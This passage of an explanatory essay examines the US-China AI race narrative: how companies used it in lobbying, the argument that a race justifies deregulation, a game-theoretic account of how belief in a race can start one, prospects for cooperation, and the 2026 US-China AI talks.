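Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim about the Chinese state holds up fairly well. ChinaTalk also judged that the Skeptic won the debate, especially on government policy, but warned that this could change. His claim that the race is between US companies needs more qualification. American companies have far more money and computing power, but several Chinese companies are only months behind and have the same stated goal. Outsiders know much less about what China's leaders discuss in private than about what they publish, so confidence that Beijing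 isn't racing should be moderate at best.

### How American companies have used the race

"When the Chips Are Down" (2026), which Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote with Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how technology companies have used the race narrative to seek particular policies. Liu's article for Transformer, which draws heavily on the paper, uses advertisements, congressional testimony, lobbying campaigns and policy submissions to compare what companies said about China with what they wanted from Washington.

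The narrative took off in 2017, when China announced that it aimed to be a world leader in AI by 2030. The next year, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that limits on innovations such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. Defence contractors used the same fear to argue for more military AI. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir and Scale AI, two of the companies pressing for increases, won large contracts, though this doesn't show that their lobbying caused the increase.

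Under President Biden, the race narrative came to focus on AGI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how early concern about anyone misusing advanced AI narrowed to concern about China, and then led to the sweeping export controls of October 2022. Liu links this shift to a network of officials, think tanks and funders who came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance.

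The Trump administration still describes a race with China, but one to spread American technology rather than to reach AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction. David Sacks, then the administration's AI czar, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". This definition suits Nvidia, which argues that America wins by selling its chips abroad. Beating China has thus been used to justify both withholding chips from China and selling them to it.

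The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". The 2024 bill would have made AI companies test powerful models for safety before release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, though not necessarily because of the warning.

OpenAI's 2025 submission on Trump's AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every policy proposal, from faster data-centre construction to looser copyright rules for training data. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Liu cites, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later decided that this was just a sales pitch.

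Anthropic only partly fits the pattern. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been one of the main proponents of the race to AGI, and in 2024 he proposed that allied countries scale up AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. But he has used the race to argue for tighter export controls, and none of Liu's examples of lobbying against regulation involves Anthropic. Export controls also serve Anthropic's interests, because they hold back its Chinese competitors.

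A claim that benefits the person making it can still be true, so none of this shows that the race is imaginary. Companies that stand to gain would probably warn about China whether or not it was racing, so their warnings are very weak evidence either way. Some of the evidence of self-interest is also ambiguous. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, much of it in energy, chips and data centres. He profits if people believe him, but someone who sincerely expected superintelligence would make the same investments.

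The critics have interests of their own. Liu discloses that Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funds the centre where she is a resident journalist. Hashim, one of her co-authors, edits Transformer. Coefficient Giving also gave $30 million to OpenAI, has close links with Anthropic, and backed two think tanks that Liu says helped shape Biden's approach. Liu deserves credit for including her own funder in the story, but readers should still judge her article as they would a company's submission, by whether its evidence holds up.

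A guest on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) said that people in both countries use the idea of a race to advance other goals, though more so in the United States. Chinese labs that present AGI research as AI adoption do something similar, since they too describe their plans in terms their government wants to hear.

### The race as an argument against regulation

Whether or not China is racing to AGI, American companies and officials have cited a race to oppose regulation at home. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk through oversight. In May 2025, for instance, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which never became law. Supporters said America needed it to avoid losing to China.

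Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, asks whether deregulation would make a country safer even if the race were real, rather than trying to show that it isn't. He argues that deregulation would do so only if a lead in AI lasts, regulation slows innovation substantially, and the extra speed brings more security than danger.

On the first point, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Advocates of racing can use the same figures to argue the opposite, since a rule that delays developers by a few months matters more when the lead is only a few months long. On the second, much of the research he cites concerns environmental rules, which generally had small effects on competitiveness. The same may not be true of testing AI models before release.

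Abiri's third objection, the hardest to answer, is that weaker oversight makes it easier for attackers to use AI in cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons, and being ahead of China doesn't protect Americans from either. Advocates of weaker oversight would have to show that a short lead is worth more than the protection given up to get it, which Abiri thinks they usually assume.

The argument also tends to assume that China won't regulate AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say that US policymakers often hear this, although China has been working on a broad AI law since 2023. ChinaTalk recounts that Baidu showed its chatbot ERNIE in March 2023 but had to delay its general release for months while regulators finished their rules and granted a licence. The rules had more to do with political control than with fears about AGI, but Beijing was willing to impose the delay just as Chinese companies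 were trying to catch up with ChatGPT.

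## Whether talk of a race can cause one, and what cooperation remains possible

Companies that cite a race to avoid regulation could also help start one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned of this in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), years before most of today's arguments about AGI. They treated talk of a race, an actual race and one side's victory as separate dangers.

Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it makes caution look weak and cooperation look naive. An actual race would add pressure to cut corners on safety and governance and make conflict more likely. If one side won, a small group could gain enormous power over everyone else. But Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that the talk reflected real changes, including China's announcement of ambitious goals for AI.

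As an alternative, they suggested presenting AI as a shared project for the global good, with countries cooperating on safety where failures would be most dangerous. Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. He raised the possibility of a joint AGI project and a global agreement to share the benefits, and asked what would be "good enough" if the ideal couldn't be achieved.

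Some of the concern about conflict comes from role-playing. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes lessons from Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and AI companies. Running the game had made its facilitators much more worried about war. They feared that a state about to lose would attack before its rival could deploy a transformative system. They had also grown more willing to accept a Chinese victory, provided an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states, because the games China "won" were often those in which players had done most to reduce the risks. The games provide useful scenarios but weak evidence about real governments, since the results depend on what the players and designers already believe.

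### How a belief can start a race

The mechanism is a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel threatened and respond in kind. Suppose neither government is racing or wants to, but American officials sincerely come to believe that China is. They restrict chip sales and loosen safety rules as a precaution. Chinese officials see these measures as a bid for dominance, so advisers who think AGI is far off lose influence to those who want to build it first. Beijing then concentrates its chips in a few labs and makes their work secret. American officials notice, and the two countries are now in the race those officials had warned about.

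Robert Jervis, the political scientist who did most to develop the idea of the security dilemma, argued in 1978 that it is worst when states can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI often poses this problem, since a model that finds software flaws for engineers to fix can also find flaws for attackers to exploit. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI capabilities the way spies counted planes and missiles, and that tests of them are imprecise. Each side therefore has to guess how strong the other is, and may base its guess on a frightening story.

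An example with invented payoffs shows how a change of belief alone can cause a race. Two states each choose whether to be careful or to race, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the payoff to the state making the choice.

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival is careful, a state can expect 4*p* from care and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from racing. Care is the better choice only if *p* is above 2/3. A state that puts the chance at 0.8 expects 3.2 from care and 2.8 from racing, so it is careful. If speeches and briefings lower its estimate to 0.5, it expects 2 from care and 2.5 from racing, so it races. Its rival then has no reason to stay careful, and both get 2 instead of the 4 they could have had.

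If the payoff for racing against a careful rival were 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner gains lasting dominance, racing would be worth 2 + 3*p*. That is more than the 4*p* from being careful, however trustworthy the rival seems. Neither talk of a race nor reassurance would then change the decision. Only measures that changed the payoffs, such as inspections or penalties, could stop the race.

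So the dispute is partly over which game the two countries are playing. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes something close to the second version, in which the first-mover advantage is so large that both governments keep developing technology they know is unsafe, because each is more afraid of the other getting it first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes something close to the first, in which racing benefits a country only if its rival races too.

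Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state that holds back makes its rival substantially less likely to race, partly by changing what the rival thinks it has to gain. The obvious objection is that China might race whatever America does. They deny that this is certain, and they don't say what America should do if it were.

Watching how the two countries behave can't fully settle the question, because a state in the first game that puts *p* at 0.5 will race just as hard as a state in the second. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, makes a similar point in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), arguing that people can race in earnest even when going fast isn't in their own interest.

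The first game also does not settle how much rhetoric matters. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, the threshold was one in nine, so only an extremely alarming story could start a race. Rhetoric is most dangerous when a government is already nearly undecided.

### Whether American rhetoric has changed Chinese behaviour

Good evidence supports the American half of the mechanism. According to Lawfare, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to build AI into various systems on the grounds that "speed wins", and said moving too slowly was a bigger risk than imperfectly aligned AI. Vice President JD Vance warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. Both gave the race as their reason, though they might have favoured speed anyway.

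There is far less evidence that talk of a race affects Chinese policy. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, argues that us-versus-them language gives China a reason to join a race. Contributors to a Cambridge essay collection, covered in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, think the accuracy of the arms-race framing matters less than its potential to become self-fulfilling. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is evidence that Beijing has changed a policy because of what Americans said.

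The best candidates for a Chinese policy change prompted by American talk of a race are China's commitment to explore AGI in its 2026 Five-Year Plan and the state's stake in DeepSeek. Both followed loud American calls for a race, but they also followed more than two years of export controls and the success of DeepSeek's R1 model, either of which could explain them. China set its 2030 goal for AI in 2017, before most of the American talk began.

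The effects of export controls are especially hard to separate from those of rhetoric. Rhetoric can work only by changing what Beijing believes about American intentions, whereas a chip shortage would push China to make its own chips even if no American official had ever mentioned a race. China's response after Washington partly reopened sales is therefore informative. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there had been few Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 because China was trying to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That same week the Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions again, including on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

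If Beijing expected this, it had good reason not to depend on the H200. But that would be a response more to Washington's actions than to its rhetoric, and a country can want its own chip industry without racing to build AGI. Rhetoric most plausibly affected Chinese behaviour indirectly, because fear of a race helped to justify the controls, which gave China a strong reason to become self-sufficient. It is reasonable to worry that talk alone has pushed China towards AGI, but there is little evidence that it has.

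### Cooperation without shared values

Better understanding might help prevent a race if misplaced fear can start one. *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) argues that people usually underestimate how much misunderstandings undermine trust between East Asia and the West, and overestimate how much real disagreements over values do. Four of the five authors, including Ó hÉigeartaigh, belonged to a joint British-Chinese research centre. The paper grew out of a 2019 workshop with scholars from Britain, China and Japan, some of whom knew of meetings about Chinese AI that had excluded Chinese participants.

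Their most telling example is the translation of China's 2017 AI plan. In the version they prefer, the plan aimed to make the country "a primary AI innovation center of the world by 2030", but some English versions have "the world's primary AI innovation center". Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's executive chairman, then told an audience that the Chinese government had said "By 2030 they will dominate the industries of AI." The small change in wording turned an ambition to be among the leaders into a plan for dominance. Widely reported American figures for China's public spending on AI research may also have been wrong by a factor of ten.

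The authors make similar points about privacy and China's social credit system, which Western commentators often described as a single score for every citizen when it was a patchwork of separate schemes. They accept that some disputes are more than misunderstandings, and expect deep differences to remain over, for instance, the relationship between the individual and the state and how closely civilian and military work should mix.

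The authors think countries can still agree on what to do where their values do differ. They borrow the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people settle a particular case without settling the principles behind it. In the philosopher John Rawls's similar idea of an "overlapping consensus", different groups support the same rule for different reasons. Buddhist and Western traditions have very different views of the human person, for example, but both can support human rights. With military AI, one government might want a person to approve every strike because it values human dignity, and another because it fears losing control of its army.

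Critics of this approach worry that such agreements will be too vague to mean anything, or will collapse under pressure. The authors reply that a rule is sturdier if several value systems support it. That seems right for a rule each side wants for its own reasons, but not for one that either side would gain by breaking. They cite the treaty banning nuclear weapons as proof that countries can agree without sharing an ethical theory. The treaty does show that, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined it.

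Their recommendations are mostly for universities. They want joint research on where global rules are needed and where countries can safely differ, better translations of important documents (they praise Ding's), conferences that alternate between continents, and exchanges for doctoral students and postdocs. They hope this will create an international community of experts like the arms-control specialists who helped Washington and Moscow reach a common understanding of nuclear risks.

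Gabbott writes in *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance* that the paper got "surprisingly little attention" outside academia. Its main limitation, which it acknowledges, is that it doesn't work out how power and political tension would affect cooperation. Exchange programmes can correct a mistranslation, but they can't do much when two governments understand each other and still want incompatible things.

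### When rivals share safety technology

Ding has studied nuclear safety cooperation between governments that were unmistakably enemies. In "Keep Your Enemies Safer" (2024), he asked why states sometimes help a rival make its nuclear weapons safer and sometimes refuse. Helping can reduce the risk of an accidental launch, which would hurt both sides, but it can also reveal how a country's own weapons work and might make the rival confident enough to keep more weapons ready to fire.

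One of the technologies was the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a warhead without authorization. In the early 1960s, American officials deliberately shared the basic idea with the Soviet Union. In the 1990s, Washington declined to help China with similar locks. Ding argues that how easily a country can share such technology depends largely on its complexity. Officials can convey a simple idea in a speech, but more advanced locks are part of the weapon's design, so sharing them requires long contact between engineers and considerable trust.

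Some AI safety knowledge is probably safer for rivals to share than the rest. A government could publish a test for whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon without giving much away. Explaining how a lab keeps its best model under control could reveal how the lab built it, and some methods for making models safer also make them more useful. This suggests sharing testing methods and accident reports first and leaving the labs' inner workings until later, if ever.

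Ding and Li (2026) write about industry associations and AI safety in China. These associations could help cooperation because much of safety is ordinary engineering practice, which companies may learn from one another without a treaty.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics of cooperation can accept all this and still doubt that it will restrain either country. Their most basic objection is that the two governments' interests conflict. If each would gain most by racing while the other holds back, as in the second game, better communication would only make that clearer to them. Bessent told CNBC that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models is for American labs to keep their lead, and on that view a promise to slow down would be a security risk.

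An agreement on AI would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a model can be copied onto another computer, and the same model can serve a hospital or an army. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) judges traditional arms control a poor fit for AGI and suggests new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. Large data centres are easier to find than software, so a limit on big training runs might be enforceable for a while, but it would become less so as developers learned to do more with fewer chips.

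Sceptics also suspect that China uses talk of governance to gain an advantage. On autonomous weapons, for example, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues note that China supported a ban on battlefield use but not on development or production. That let Beijing take a principled position without stopping any of its own work. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards". Rules written jointly would give China a say that it lacks in American-led groups. Jiemian's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman objected to "closed and exclusive" circles after the United States and nine other countries signed an AI declaration in November.

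An offer made out of self-interest can still be worthwhile, and Washington has its own reasons for preferring groups it leads. The sceptics have a strong case against any agreement that requires one side to give up an advantage and trust the other to do the same. Their case is much weaker against measures such as an accident hotline, which doesn't require either side to give up its lead.

### What the 2026 talks agreed

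The two governments agreed to try some of these measures during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. They would set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which are almost identical except for the name of the technology. The White House called it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the Chinese State Council called it "AI".

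Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that the agreement left unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

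In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Ding's nuclear cases suggest that rivals can share this sort of knowledge most easily. But according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives few details about the guardrails. The most specific account came from Bessent, who said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He first described the commitment as covering "any military decisions" and then as covering "major" operations. A rule for major operations could still let a drone choose its own targets. Joe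 Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new commitment would extend that promise, but neither country has an obvious way to check that the other is keeping it.

These talks are evidence that rivalry doesn't rule out all cooperation, since the two governments reached an agreement in the same week that Washington tightened its chip controls. They are much weaker evidence that either government would accept limits on its most advanced AI. Nothing agreed so far requires a lab to delay a model or a government to give up an advantage. In terms of the earlier example, a working incident channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, and so keep its estimate of *p* from falling sharply in a crisis, but it wouldn't change the payoffs.
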